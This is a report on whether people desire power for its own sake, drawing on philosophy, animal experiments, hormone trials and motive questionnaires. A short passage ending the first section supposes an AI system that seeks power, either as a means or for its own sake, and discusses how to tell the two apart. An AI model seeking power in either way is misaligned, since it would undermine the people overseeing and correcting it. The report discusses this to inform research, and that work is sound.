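# Do people want power for its own sake, and what does the answer say about AI?

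## What would it mean to want power for its own sake?

People seek power over others in families, workplaces, armies and governments, and writers have argued for centuries about why. Some hold that humans have a distinct drive to dominate others, which would persist even if dominating brought them nothing else. Others hold that people mostly want what power brings (money, admiration, security, freedom from interference) and would be content to get those things some other way. Philosophers framed the dispute, and biologists, psychologists, economists and management researchers have since gathered evidence on it.

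An ordinary promotion shows why that evidence is hard to interpret. Suppose a nurse applies to manage her ward. The job pays more, and her colleagues and parents would look up to her. She would set her own hours and no longer answer to a boss who has a temper and rewrites her shifts at two days' notice. She could change how the night staff hand over patients, which she has wanted to do for years. She would also decide the rota, leave and appraisals of fourteen other nurses, who would have to do as she told them. Because the job brings all of these together, nobody can tell from her application which of them she wants, and she may not know herself.

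Philosophers call a desire instrumental when a person wants something as a means to something else, and intrinsic when she wants it for itself. The nurse wants power for its own sake if she would still want to decide for the other nurses without the pay, the admiration, the escape, the hours or the new handover. A desire can be both, as when someone wants to cook because she enjoys it and because she needs to eat. So the question worth arguing about is how much of the desire for power is intrinsic, and in how many people.

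### Power, status, autonomy and dominance

Power here means the ability to determine what happens to other people, with or without their consent. Scholars have defined it in many other ways. *Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2015) tabulates 23 definitions from the research literature, starting with the sociologist Max Weber's, the ability to carry out one's own will. Later entries include influence, control over resources, and acting free from other people's influence. The paper's own definition is "having the discretion and the means to asymmetrically enforce one's will over others", and it counts freedom from others' influence as part of power between people. That may be fine for describing managers, but it makes it harder to say what the nurse wants, because ruling her colleagues and escaping her boss would both count as power.

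Her escape is an example of autonomy, which means control over one's own outcomes and freedom from other people's interference. A widower with a pension and a cottage has a good deal of autonomy but little power over others. A junior prison officer has power but little autonomy. He decides many things for the prisoners on his landing, while his superiors decide his hours, methods and uniform.

Status, which psychologists also call prestige, is the respect, admiration and deference that others give freely. In *Power*, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell (1938) distinguished power from glory using the example of Britain, where the Prime Minister has more power than glory and the King has more glory than power. In his Nobel lecture, *What Desires Are Politically Important?*, Russell (1950) added that film stars in the United States had more glory than anyone else, yet a congressional committee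 with no glory at all could humble them.

Dominance is rank that a person holds by force, threat or intimidation, so that others yield out of fear. *The dominance, prestige, and leadership account of social power motives* (Suessenbach, Loughnan and colleagues, 2019) gives Stalin as its example of rank by intimidation and Stephen Hawking as its example of rank by admiration, and treats both as powerful. On the narrower definition of power used here, Hawking had enormous status but not much power. A person can also have power without dominance. For example, a trustee who decides which applicants get a grant determines what happens to people who have never heard of him and don't fear him.

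A dominance motive is a desire to make others do one's will, rather than a desire for what their obedience yields. Someone can dominate others without having this motive. An armed robber, for example, dominates the cashier but wants only the money in the till. An intrinsic desire for power also need not be a dominance motive, since the trustee might enjoy deciding strangers' fortunes without wanting them to obey him.

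### Power as a means

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic statement that people want power as a means. In "Of the Difference of Manners", the eleventh chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he attributes to people in general a "restless desire of power after power" that ends only when they die. Readers sometimes mistake this for a description of lust for power, which is how it sounds out of context.

Hobbes starts from the claim that human desires never end. A person who gets one thing goes on to want another, so she cares about satisfying her future desires as well as her present ones. But other people compete for riches, honour and command, and a competitor wins by killing, subduing, supplanting or repelling his rival. Someone who fears oppression therefore has reason to strike first or look for allies. So even a person who would be content with moderate power has to acquire more, because she cannot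 otherwise be sure of keeping the means to live well that she already has.

Hobbes then turns to kings, the people for whom security is least of a problem. Once they have secured their power through laws at home and wars abroad, they develop a new desire. Some want fame from conquest, some want ease and sensual pleasure, and others want to be admired for excellence in some art. None of these kings goes on wanting command for its own sake. But Hobbes writes that the cause of the restless desire is "not always" the hope of a more intense delight, which leaves room for a few people in whom it is.

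Hobbes also uses the word "power" loosely. When he speaks of "riches, honour, command, or other power", he counts money and reputation as power alongside the ability to give orders. In that broad sense, anyone who saves for old age desires power, so the claim that everyone desires it is weaker than it seems. But his argument from insecurity still holds if power means only the ability to give orders. A nurse who becomes ward manager, then wants to be matron, then wants a seat on the hospital board, might only be making sure that no one with a temper ever sets her shifts again. Hobbes would expect a frightened person to seek power without limit even if her tastes were modest.

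### Power as an end

Russell attributed the same endless striving to a desire for power itself. He told his Nobel audience that this desire, like vanity, is insatiable, and that only omnipotence could satisfy it completely. He placed it among the desires that would keep human beings restless even in Paradise. Here he disagrees with Hobbes, whose reason for seeking more power would be gone in Paradise because nobody there threatens anyone's holdings.

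In *Power*, Russell argues partly against economists, Marx among them, who took material self-interest to be the fundamental motive. In the chapter *The Impulse to Power*, he replies that the desire for goods, once separated from power and glory, is finite and can be satisfied by a moderate income. Rich men who buy a compliant legislature, or a gallery of Old Masters that experts picked for them, are not after comfort. So people may want money as a means to power, the reverse of the usual assumption.

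Later in the book, Russell draws a distinction that researchers still quote, between desiring power as a means and desiring it as an end. A politician who desires it as a means goes into public life because he wants certain measures enacted. One who desires it as an end wants only personal success and adopts whatever programme seems most likely to bring it. He will "choose his objective by the possibility of securing it". An observer can therefore look for someone who keeps pursuing office while changing their aims.

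The contrast picks out people who don't care about policy, but it doesn't establish whether they care about power. "Personal success" includes a salary, a car with a driver and newspaper coverage, and a politician who cared only for those would change programmes just as readily as one who cared only for power.

Russell uses the word even more broadly than Hobbes. In its widest sense, he writes, love of power is the desire to produce intended effects on the outer world, "whether human or non-human", so a man who loves his neighbour will want the power to make him happy. In the Nobel lecture he attributes most of the pursuit of knowledge to love of power. By that standard everyone with a purpose has it, and a doctor who wants to rid a town of yellow fever has it in full. His petty tyrants are much closer to the question about the nurse. He describes a boss who gets more satisfaction from refusing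 an employee's legitimate request for leave than from granting it, and an official who enjoys refusing building permits. Neither man gains anything else by refusing. If many such people exist, the instrumental view is hard to defend, but Russell treats them as common knowledge and cites no evidence.

Russell gives one detailed case of love of power "as nearly pure as possible". Baron Holstein controlled the foreign policy of the German Empire from 1890 to 1906. He lived in a slum, avoided the Kaiser, and refused invitations to court, saying he owned no court dress. He held secrets with which he could blackmail the Chancellor and many of the Kaiser's friends. Wealth and fame plainly did not interest him, so his case is good evidence against the view that people want power only for wealth or fame. But Russell also reports that Holstein used the blackmail to force the adoption of the foreign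 policy he preferred. Russell's own model of a man who wants power as a means is a politician with measures to enact, and Holstein fits that model too, so even Russell's best example is ambiguous.

Elsewhere Russell also gives instrumental reasons for wanting power. He says it is natural to desire power because it lets people realise more of their desires and secures deference from others. He never claimed that everyone has a strong desire for power for its own sake. He thought love of power was almost universal in limited forms but rare in its absolute form. People like to be in charge of business they feel competent to handle, and prefer to follow a leader in the rest. He also thought that wherever office is open to all, the people who love power most are the most likely to get it. If he is right about that, finding little intrinsic desire for power in ordinary people would not show that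 presidents have little of it.

### A means that becomes an end

Something people want as a means can also become an end over time. John Stuart Mill gives the example of money in *Utilitarianism* (1863). Coins are originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and people want them for what they will buy. But people come to associate money with everything it has bought, and many end up wanting to possess it more than to use it. That desire keeps growing even as their desires for the things money buys fade.

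Mill thinks most of the desire for power works like this. Unlike money, power and fame also carry some immediate pleasure that at least seems natural to them. But he thinks the strongest attraction of power is still the "immense aid" it gives to all a person's other wishes. The association with those wishes makes the direct desire for power so intense, and in some people stronger than every other desire. Mill therefore thinks people acquire most of their desire for power, though a small part may be inborn.

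This was awkward for Mill, because he also maintained that people desire nothing except happiness. He answered that when a person wants power for itself, it has become part of her happiness. G. E. Moore, in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), called Mill's admissions a "naked and glaring contradiction" of his theory. Moore may well be right, but the dispute is useful here mainly because we have to decide whether a nurse who enjoys giving orders wants to give them only as a means to the enjoyment. If we say she does, we make every desire for an enjoyable thing instrumental and settle the matter before we look at any evidence. It is better to count enjoyment of the deciding itself as wanting power for its own sake, and to count pay, praise and safety as the other benefits.

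Seventy-odd years after Mill, the American psychologist Gordon Allport turned the idea into a general theory of motives. *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (Allport, 1937) argues against psychologists who traced every adult interest to a handful of instincts. He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but then sustain themselves, so that their remaining connection to the earlier motives is only historical. He called this functional autonomy, meaning the autonomy of the motive, not a person's freedom from interference. His examples include a wealthy banker who once went to sea to earn a living and still craves it, and a miser who learned thrift in poverty. His closest example to wanting power is a businessman, long since secure, who works himself into ill health and sometimes back into poverty to carry on his plans.

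Allport also cited animal experiments. Rats that would learn a habit only when hungry often kept performing it when full. Rats that had learned a long, difficult path to a goal kept taking it for a time after learning a short, easy one. In another study, the experimenter put collodion, a sticky film, on rats' ears. A month after the experiment began, the rats were still making many cleaning movements, though a microscope showed no trace of irritation.

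These results show that behaviour can continue after its original purpose is gone. Whether they show a new *desire* is less clear. Mill had already observed that people keep doing things from habit that they no longer want for their own sake. A retired headmaster who orders his dinner guests about may be enjoying himself, or may never have learned another way to talk. Allport's contemporary William McDougall argued similarly that walking and dressing are thoroughly practised skills, yet the skill itself drives nobody to walk or dress. Allport conceded that a habit loses its force once perfected, but answered that lasting interests keep theirs because nobody ever completes them, as no scholar finishes learning. Power would fit that description rather well if Russell is right that only omnipotence would complete the pursuit of it. But this extends Allport's theory, and he gives no evidence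 about power.

Russell asserts that experience of power increases the love of it, and mentions well-to-do ladies before 1914 whose pleasure in ordering servants about grew steadily with age. We would expect this pattern if the desire for power were acquired. But people who hold power may have differed from everyone else before they got it, a problem Sturm and Antonakis stress about research on power generally. A minister who cannot bear to leave office after twenty years might have learned to love power there, or might have been unwilling to give it up from the start.

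### Why a desire evolved, and what the desire is for

Biologists distinguish ultimate explanations, which concern why a behaviour exists, from proximate explanations, which concern how it works (Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West, 2011, *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*). It therefore doesn't follow, as is popularly argued, that people really want power for the resources it brings because high rank brought our ancestors food and mates. Those benefits could explain why people evolved to want power without being what people want from it today.

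The proximate explanation for why a child eats a mango is that it tastes sweet. The ultimate explanation is presumably that ancestors who liked sweet things took in more energy and left more descendants. The child doesn't want energy, and will eat the mango even after a full dinner. If rank brought our ancestors more food and more mates, natural selection could have given people hunger, lust and enough intelligence to notice that rank helps with both. It could also have given them a liking for rank itself, as it gave them a liking for sugar. The ultimate explanation is the same in both cases, but only in the second would people want rank even when it brought neither food nor mates. We can't tell which happened just from knowing that rank was useful, so we can't infer an inborn drive to dominate from that alone.

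Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, recommends dropping the term "ultimate cause" because biologists use it both for causes in the distant past and for adaptive function, or what a trait was good for. Here, "ultimate" refers only to adaptive function. Haig's distinction also helps keep Mill and Allport straight, since the nurse's years under a bad boss are a historical cause of what she wants now and have nothing to do with natural selection.

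Suessenbach and colleagues conflate the two kinds of history when they borrow Allport's term. They propose that evolution left people with a "functionally autonomous" dominance motive, which they define as a desire to coerce others into adhering to one's will. This motive, they say, keeps people acting dominant even when that does not bring them power in the long run. This is a reasonable hypothesis about an inherited motive, but Allport was describing motives that people acquire during their lives, and he proposed the idea as an alternative to explaining motives by instinct.

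### Removal, price and substitution

If neither a person's career nor the history of her species settles what she wants, researchers have to change her circumstances and watch what she does. There are three obvious ways to do this. Researchers use these methods, but the names for them are this report's own.

The removal test is a way to check whether people still seek power when it brings no other benefit. For example, the nurse could be offered the authority to draw up the rota in secret, with no extra pay or title, her own shifts safe whether or not she accepts, and the night handover already fixed. If she still wants the job, the most likely remaining reason is that she wants to make the decisions. The test's weakness is that people may still expect a benefit after an experimenter has removed it. Russell once took in two little girls from Estonia who had nearly died in a famine. They had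 plenty to eat in his house, but they spent their leisure stealing potatoes from neighbouring farms and hoarding them. They may have come to want potatoes for their own sake, but more likely they did not believe that the food would last.

The price test measures how much of another good people will give up to get or keep power. The largest pay cut the nurse would accept to run the ward shows how strongly she wants to run it, and it can be compared across people, but it doesn't show why she wants to. Russell writes that the Prussian general Blücher saw Napoleon's palaces in 1814 and called him a fool for having all that and running after Moscow. Napoleon certainly gave up a great deal. Russell took this as a sign that he preferred power to glory, but Hobbes could have taken it as another king's attempt to secure by war what he already had.

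The substitution test supplies the suspected real goal by another route and checks whether the desire for power fades. If the nurse withdraws her application once the boss with the temper is transferred to another hospital, commanding the other fourteen was probably never her real goal. If she doesn't withdraw it, the experimenter may only have guessed the wrong goal. She might have been thinking of her parents, for example. Even a desire that survives five substitutes can still be instrumental to a sixth goal that nobody thought to offer.

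Researchers can fill some of these gaps by combining methods. In *Who wants Power?*, Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) remove reasons other than power for wanting to make a decision about strangers' earnings, then ask how much people will pay to make it.

An AI system might seek power only as a means to some other goal, with no desire to dominate anyone, or it might come to want power for its own sake. The difference matters because giving the system another way to reach its goal could stop it from seeking power only in the first case.

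## Did evolution give humans a drive to dominate?

Natural selection may have given people a liking for rank itself. Other animals are useful for studying this because they lack some human motives for seeking rank, such as earning a salary or impressing parents, and an experimenter can ensure that a rat wins neither food nor a mate by fighting. Experiments of this kind suggest that some rodents find winning a fight rewarding in itself. It is much harder to infer from them that a nurse who wants to run her ward likes rank for its own sake.

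### How animals settle who yields

A dominance hierarchy is a stable ranking in which lower animals yield to higher ones. Suessenbach and colleagues point out that even crayfish and lizards form them. The ranking develops through repeated contests between pairs. Nelson, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Molecular and neural control of social hierarchy by forebrain-thalamocortical circuit*, followed this process in male mice that had never met. They put the mice into groups of four and ran every pair through the tube test, in which two mice meet head-on in a narrow tube and the first one out loses. At first, a mouse that beat an opponent one day could easily lose to it the next. The mice then spent about a week intruding on one another's home cages, where they could attack or flee. After that, the same mice kept winning in the tube.

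Heavier mice did not rank higher, and neither did mice that attacked more in the cages. The mice that ended up at the bottom had behaved more defensively, for example by avoiding their opponents. Earlier researchers had linked high rank to aggression among cage-mates, so these results may only hold for strangers.

When two animals compete, both can do better if the weaker one yields than if they fight. Suppose two mice want a piece of food worth 10 units to each, a fight would set each back 6 units in injury and lost energy, and the stronger mouse wins 80% of fights. If they fight, the stronger mouse can expect to gain 2 units (80% of 10, minus 6) and the weaker one to lose 4. If the weaker mouse yields, it gets nothing and the stronger one gets all 10. Both outcomes are better than fighting, so once both mice can tell who would win, a threat is enough to make the weaker one yield.

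But both mice in this example want the food and don't care about rank, and they would still form a hierarchy. So hierarchies alone, in animals or in people, are not evidence of a drive to dominate.

### What rank was worth

Dominant animals get better access to food, shelter and mates, and they leave more offspring, according to *Single cell transcriptomic representation of social dominance in prefrontal cortex*. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) found that high-status men also have a reproductive advantage, but a much smaller one than high-ranking males of other primate species. It pooled 288 results from 46 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.19 between men's status and their reproductive success. The correlation between rank and mating success in other primates was about 0.66 (0.80 on the transformed scale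 used in the paper). A correlation of 0.19 means that status accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in men's reproductive success, which is still enough for selection to act on over many generations.

However, "status" in these studies includes height, strength, hunting skill, wealth and political influence, and a man can be the best hunter in camp without intimidating others. The result therefore supports an evolved desire for status at least as well as it supports an evolved desire to dominate.

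Von Rueden, Gurven and Kaplan (2011), in *Why Do Men Seek Status?*, separated dominance from prestige among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon. They counted a man as dominant if he was likely to win a physical confrontation and as prestigious if he had influence across the community. Both kinds of men had more children within marriage than other men their age, but only the prestigious men also lost fewer children. Both could count on support from allies and deference from competitors, but other people did not give them extra food. The biggest advantages of high status were a younger wife and more allies, according to UC Santa Barbara, where two of the researchers worked. So a Tsimane man who sought prestige would have left at least as many descendants as one who sought dominance.

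### What makes a mouse win, and whether it likes winning

Some brain circuits in mice affect which mouse wins a contest. In *History of winning remodels thalamo-PFC circuit to reinforce social dominance*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2017) recorded from the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain, while mice competed in the tube. *The Neural Circuit Architecture of Social Hierarchy in Rodents and Primates* reports that some neurons there fire when a mouse pushes or resists but not when it retreats. When Zhou and colleagues activated the region, the mouse won at once, and when they inhibited it, the mouse lost.

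They could also change a mouse's rank for longer by strengthening or weakening the input to this region from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Past wins act through the same input, which helps explain why winners tend to keep winning. Success in one kind of contest also carried over to another through this circuit. Nelson and colleagues later activated neurons in the same part of the thalamus and found that bottom-ranked mice competed much better, while top-ranked mice performed as before.

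These circuits affect whether a mouse wins, but a mouse that pushes harder does not necessarily want to win more. Stimulation might have made it less afraid, or more persistent in general. A mouse in the tube also has an ordinary reason to push, because another mouse is blocking its way.

In *An appetite for aggressive behavior?*, Börchers, Carl and colleagues (2023) tested whether winning is rewarding by seeing if rats would return to a place where they had won. They gave 12 male and 11 female rats unlimited food and let each explore an arena with two compartments, noting which one it liked less. On each of the next four days, the rat spent ten minutes in that compartment with an unfamiliar rat of its own sex that was about 30% lighter and so easier to beat. It spent another ten minutes alone in the other compartment. When the rats could again move freely, both males and females spent more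 time than before on the side where they had fought. In a second group of rats, a drug that blocks one receptor for dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, eliminated the preference.

This is close to a removal test, since the rats were fighting for neither food nor mates. But they lived alone and the other compartment was empty, so they may have just liked the company. They were aggressive for only 7 or 8% of their time with the intruder, though they were friendly for even less. Lee, Venniro and colleagues note in *Operant social self-administration in male CD1 mice* (2024) that female mice will press a lever just to be with a cage-mate.

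Other experiments are harder to explain by loneliness. *Habenula as a Neural Substrate for Aggressive Behavior* describes one in which aggressive mice came to prefer the place where they had fought, while unaggressive mice came to avoid it. About 19% of male mice of the CD1 strain will choose attacking another mouse over food, and persist even when experimenters punish them for it. What they give up and endure is a measure of how much they want to attack. The review *Dopamine modulation of aggression* reports that dopamine in one of the brain's main reward areas also rises when a mouse attacks and wins, and falls when it loses.

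So some rodents probably do want to win for its own sake. It's unclear how many, because researchers often screen out unaggressive animals. Wanting to win fights also differs from wanting rank. Once its rivals gave up, a rat that wanted rank would be satisfied, but one that liked fighting would be worse off. To tell these motives apart, an experimenter would have to give a rat submissive companions without a fight, then see whether it would make an effort to keep them.

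### Testosterone

Researchers have long associated testosterone with dominance, and some have tested its effects by giving it to volunteers in small experiments. In *Testosterone Administration Decreases Generosity in the Ultimatum Game*, Zak, Kurzban and colleagues (2009) gave 25 men testosterone on one occasion and a placebo on another. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The men were 27% less generous on testosterone, but other researchers who gave the hormone to women reported that it made their offers larger.

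Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, then ran a trial in which 500 men took testosterone and 500 took a placebo. Earlier experiments that reported effects had between 24 and 118 participants. Dreber and colleagues registered nine predictions about generosity, trust, risk and competition before looking at the data, and found no evidence for any of them. In one test, the men chose between a fixed rate for each task and a tournament. The share who chose the tournament was about two percentage points higher in the testosterone group, a difference well within what chance would produce. The hormone did not have a stronger effect on this choice among men who scored higher on a dominance questionnaire. The trial was large enough to rule out all but small effects on most of these measures.

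Dreber and colleagues tested one dose, in men only, and in games about money. None of the games let a player give orders or intimidate anyone, so the trial didn't directly test a desire to dominate. In earlier studies, the same dosing method did affect men's aggression. Nave, Nadler and colleagues (2018) reported in *Single-dose testosterone administration increases men’s preference for status goods* that testosterone affected men's taste for status, which is different from dominance.

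Early exposure to testosterone might matter more than a single adult dose, but the evidence for that is no better. In a study of 205 people, those with more testosterone at birth were less likely to choose a tournament later in life, the opposite of what the researchers expected (*Do sex hormones at birth predict later-life economic preferences?*). So far, research on testosterone provides only weak support for a human drive to dominate.

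### The dominance behavioral system

The psychologist Sheri Johnson and her colleagues have drawn on animal, hormonal and psychological research to propose that humans have a "dominance behavioral system". *Transdiagnostic Approach to the Dominance Behavioral System* (Tharp, Johnson and Dev, 2021) describes it as a biologically based system that influences, among other things, how much people want dominance. *Is psychopathy a disorder or an adaptation?* describes it as one of four social systems that selection shaped in primates, along with attachment, caregiving and sex.

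Johnson, Swerdlow and colleagues (2021), in *Social dominance and multiple dimensions of psychopathology*, distinguish the desire for rank from the strategies people use to pursue it, from dominant or submissive behaviour, and from rank itself. The distinctions matter because a person can want high rank and never get it, or get it and dislike it. But they call the desire for rank "dominance motivation" even when someone pursues rank by showing competence, so their term includes the desire for status as defined in this report. Evidence of dominance motivation in this sense is therefore not by itself evidence that people want to make others do their will.

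Johnson and colleagues also tested how people react to being put in charge. They had 81 students each discuss photographs with a partner who was secretly working for the experimenters. A random draw made the student either the leader, in a large office chair, or the subordinate, in a small metal one. Students with stronger manic tendencies were less comfortable as subordinates than as leaders, while students with more symptoms of depression were more comfortable as subordinates. The researchers had also expected students who scored high on the bold, fearless side of psychopathy to dislike being subordinates, but these students reacted much the same to either role.

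The study is small, and a student who dislikes the subordinate role may only dislike having a boss. Still, the result fits what Johnson told an interviewer. As Yasmin Anwar of UC Berkeley reports, Johnson thinks some people badly want the highest rank, others are content with a middle one, and others only want to avoid the lowest. People in the last group may seek rank, but their motive seems closer to that of the nurse escaping her boss than to Stalin's.

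### Rank by admiration

In 2001, Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White argued that humans evolved a second route to high rank that needs no threats. As Suessenbach and colleagues summarise the argument, humans, unlike other animals, can acquire expert skills from one another and pass them on. A young hunter who can stay close to the best hunter in camp will learn more, and he can gain that access by offering praise and deference. Selection would then favour people who defer to experts and, once experts were receiving deference, people who want to become experts themselves.

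Evidence from foragers supports the idea that admiration can bring mates. Among the BaYaka of Central Africa, men with several wives had more living children than other men of the same age, and men who were more popular in a gift-giving game were more likely to have several wives (*Polygyny without wealth*). If our ancestors often gained wives and allies by being admired, the desire for rank they passed on may be mostly a desire for admiration.

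The two routes to rank overlap. A large man is dangerous as an enemy and useful as an ally, so his neighbours may defer to him for both reasons. Von Rueden and Jaeggi acknowledge that dominance and prestige are hard to separate. Henrich and Gil-White's theory also allows for a dominance motive, since it adds prestige as a route to rank without ruling out dominance.

Even if selection favoured a dominance motive in some people, it would not have favoured a strong one in everybody. Suessenbach and colleagues argue that a weak person who kept trying to coerce stronger ones would waste energy and get hurt, and might do better as a trusted friend. If they are right, we should expect people to differ widely in how much they want to dominate, and a few could want it much more than the population average suggests.

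### Foragers who restrain bullies

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that many foragers have a "reverse dominance hierarchy", in which the others act together against someone who tries to order them about. They mock him, disobey him or move away, and in extreme cases they kill him. If our ancestors lived like this for most of human history, open bullies would often have done badly, and selection for wanting to dominate would have been weaker than it was in other apes.

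Boehm thought that people inherited both a tendency to dominate and a strong dislike of being dominated, and that foragers have to stay vigilant because somebody always tries to dominate the others. His account is mainly a reason to doubt that the tendency to dominate usually prevails, rather than that it exists.

There are also objections to the account. Von Rueden and Jaeggi agree that mobile foragers usually decide things by consensus, at least among the men, and that coalitions restrain people who try to dominate. But they mention that people in these groups can leave, and that they depend on one another to produce food. Either fact would limit a bully's power even if nobody organised against him. Some foragers were not egalitarian. Settled groups on the west coast of North America had chiefs, and in parts of Australia the old men held power and had many wives. Modern foragers may also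 be more equal than ancient ones because they live on poorer land, though researchers dispute this.

If equality among foragers had made high status nearly worthless, status should predict reproduction less well among them than among people who farm or keep herds. Von Rueden and Jaeggi tested this and found no significant difference. The effect was 0.18 among foragers, 0.17 among people who garden with simple tools, 0.18 among farmers with ploughs and 0.29 among herders, though the figure for herders rests on only 15 results. So equality in making decisions did not stop high-status men from having more children. These men may have been good hunters and respected speakers rather than bullies, however, which is compatible with Boehm's account.

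### Apes that live together and apes that live apart

If animals seek dominance only because they live in groups and have permanent companions to outrank, then a great ape that lives mostly alone should show little interest in dominance.

Chimpanzees live in communities with several adult males, who threaten one another and form alliances to gain the top rank. Bonobos are just as closely related to us and also live in mixed-sex communities, but bonobo females often outrank males, partly because they join forces against them. Male bonobos still compete with one another for rank, often with their mothers' help. Adult orangutans spend most of their time alone, but full-grown males threaten and sometimes fight each other when they meet. A weaker male often keeps away from the calls of a stronger one.

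Animals can contest dominance without living in a group. Even rodents that grew up in isolation can show dominance when they meet another rodent. Group life seems to add lasting rankings and allies, but it doesn't determine who uses them against whom. If it did, chimpanzees and bonobos, which both live in groups, would resemble each other more closely.

The comparison does not show what an orangutan wants when he drives off a rival. He may only want access to nearby females. Three species are also too few to separate the effects of living in groups from those of diet, ancestry and how females move around.

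Biology makes it plausible that some people enjoy winning for its own sake, because other mammals have a proximate mechanism that produces something similar. It is unclear how much of human ambition that mechanism explains. A chess player may get the same pleasure from beating a stranger online without wanting to tell the stranger what to do afterwards. We have to study people, rather than other mammals, to learn whether the nurse wants to command her colleagues.

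## Is a desire to dominate separate from a desire for admiration or leadership?

A nurse who applies to run her ward might want to make the other nurses obey her, to have them admire her, or to organise the work. If these desires are separate, some people should have one without the others. Questionnaires suggest that they are partly separate, though people who have one tend to have the others too. It is much less clear from the questionnaires whether anyone wants obedience for its own sake.

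### Stories and questionnaires

For decades, psychologists studied these desires as a single "power motive". The American psychologists David McClelland and David Winter measured it by showing people pictures and asking them to make up a story about each one. A trained coder then scored the stories for signs of the motive. Winter's 1988 definition, which Suessenbach and colleagues quote, covers "having impact on others, arousing strong emotions in others, or maintaining reputation and prestige". Under this definition, a coder counts stories about a matron who threatens her staff, a matron whose farewell speech makes her staff cry, and a matron who worries about her reputation. Only the first matron dominates anyone, and the third may just want respect.

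McClelland saw part of the problem and divided the need for power into a selfish kind and a kind that serves other people. Friederichs, Waldenmeier and Baumann similarly distinguish dominant from prosocial ways of expressing it. But researchers after McClelland disagreed about where to draw the line. They disagreed, for example, about whether giving people help they hadn't asked for belongs to the selfish kind.

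Questionnaires are quicker because people just rate how much they agree with statements about themselves. If stories and questionnaires measured the same motive, people who scored high on one should score high on the other. *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures* (Köllner and Schultheiss, 2014) pooled 167 correlations from 49 papers, with 6,151 participants in all. The average correlation was 0.038 for power, which could not be distinguished from zero, and 0.139 for the desire to achieve things, also very low. Even these figures may be too high because journals publish selectively, according to *New meta-analysis*, a summary by Schultheiss's research group, HuMAN-Lab.

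McClelland's explanation was that people have two systems of motives, and that the stories they tell reveal what they find rewarding, whether or not they know it, while questionnaires record what they believe about themselves. A nurse could then sincerely deny any interest in power and still enjoy giving orders. This may be true, but there is little direct evidence that people are unaware of what their stories reveal. Schüler, Brandstätter and colleagues (2015) also compared different story-based tests and found little or no correlation between them, partly because the tests use different scoring systems. We therefore can't treat the stories as showing what people really want and the questionnaire answers as pretence.

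### Three motives in place of one

Suessenbach and colleagues replaced the single power motive with three. The dominance motive is the desire to coerce others, and the prestige motive is the desire for status, earned mainly through skills and knowledge. The leadership motive is the desire to take initiative and responsibility in a group and direct it towards a common goal. People with this motive want power that the group grants them.

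They started with 57 questionnaire items, some from older scales and some new, and kept the ones that best distinguished the three motives. They recommend a version with six items per motive. The dominance items include "I enjoy bending others to my will" and "I am willing to use aggressive tactics to get my way". One prestige item is "I feel sad if nobody recognises my unique talents and abilities", and one leadership item is "I relish opportunities in which I can lead others".

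They then gave the items to 400 people in Britain and the United States and used factor analysis, a method for finding groups of items that people tend to answer alike. A model that kept the three motives separate fitted the answers well, scoring 0.93 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually want at least 0.90. Merging any two of the motives lowered the score to about 0.79, and merging all three lowered it to 0.65. So people answer questions about coercing others differently from questions about being admired or leading.

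But people who scored high on dominance also tended to score high on the other two motives, with correlations of 0.39 for prestige and 0.48 for leadership. The model fitted slightly better when the researchers added a general factor that influenced the answers to all eighteen items. This factor accounted for 47% of the variation that the items had in common, and the three separate motives accounted for the rest. Suessenbach and colleagues interpret the general factor as a hope of gaining power that all three motives share. It could also partly reflect a willingness to admit to ambition of any kind.

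The researchers describe the Personality Research Form as the oldest and most widely used questionnaire of this type. It has a scale called "dominance", and the three new motives explained 81% of the variation in people's scores on that scale. The leadership motive explained 54% that the other two could not, and the dominance motive explained only 2%. The old "dominance" scale therefore mostly measures whether people want to lead, so older studies that used it provide little evidence about whether people want to coerce anyone.

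Altschul (2024), in *Whither dominance?*, makes the same complaint about personality research in general, arguing that many scales labelled "dominance", "leadership" and "assertiveness" measure the same thing. He accepts that dominance in this broad sense has the three parts that Suessenbach and colleagues describe, but warns against treating one part as bad and another as good. He writes that leaders also tend to advance themselves ruthlessly.

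### What the three motives predict

If the motives differ, they should also correlate with different behaviour. The table gives some of the correlations that Suessenbach and colleagues found across several samples.

| | Dominance | Prestige | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression (self-reported) | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Fear of losing reputation | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Extraversion | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
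| Leading positions held in the last five years | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Money given to a stranger | −0.13 | 0.01 | −0.12 |
| Money given after receiving nothing | −0.17 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Rank at work, US | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.28 |
| Rank at work, UK | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

The clearest differences are in the first few rows, where people describe themselves. These answers are weaker evidence than behavior because some of the questions are about much the same thing. An angry person who agrees that she wants to put challengers down hard will probably also agree that she argues a lot.

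The researchers tested this with the dictator game, in which one player splits some money and the other has to accept the split. They told 250 people that they would play four rounds for £3 each. Each person first made a split, then received nothing in two rounds, supposedly because two earlier participants had kept everything, and finally made another split. On average they gave £1.06 the first time and 73p the second time. The second recipient was a new stranger, so people who gave less were not punishing those who had given them nothing.

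Dominance was the only motive with a statistically significant correlation with giving, and only in the last round. The correlation was −0.17, so dominance accounted for about 3% of the variation in what people gave. Suessenbach and colleagues suggest that dominant people were partly retaliating. They had predicted that receiving nothing would strengthen the link between dominance and giving less, but the change from −0.13 to −0.17 could easily have been due to chance. Leadership had almost the same correlation as dominance in the first round. A person who only wanted the money would also have kept more of it, even with no wish to impose her will on anybody.

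A test with charity gave even weaker results. In it, 550 British employees could donate some of their £1.20 payment and put their names on what looked like a public list of top donors. None of the three motives correlated significantly with the amount given. When the researchers held the other two motives constant, people with stronger dominance motives gave slightly less.

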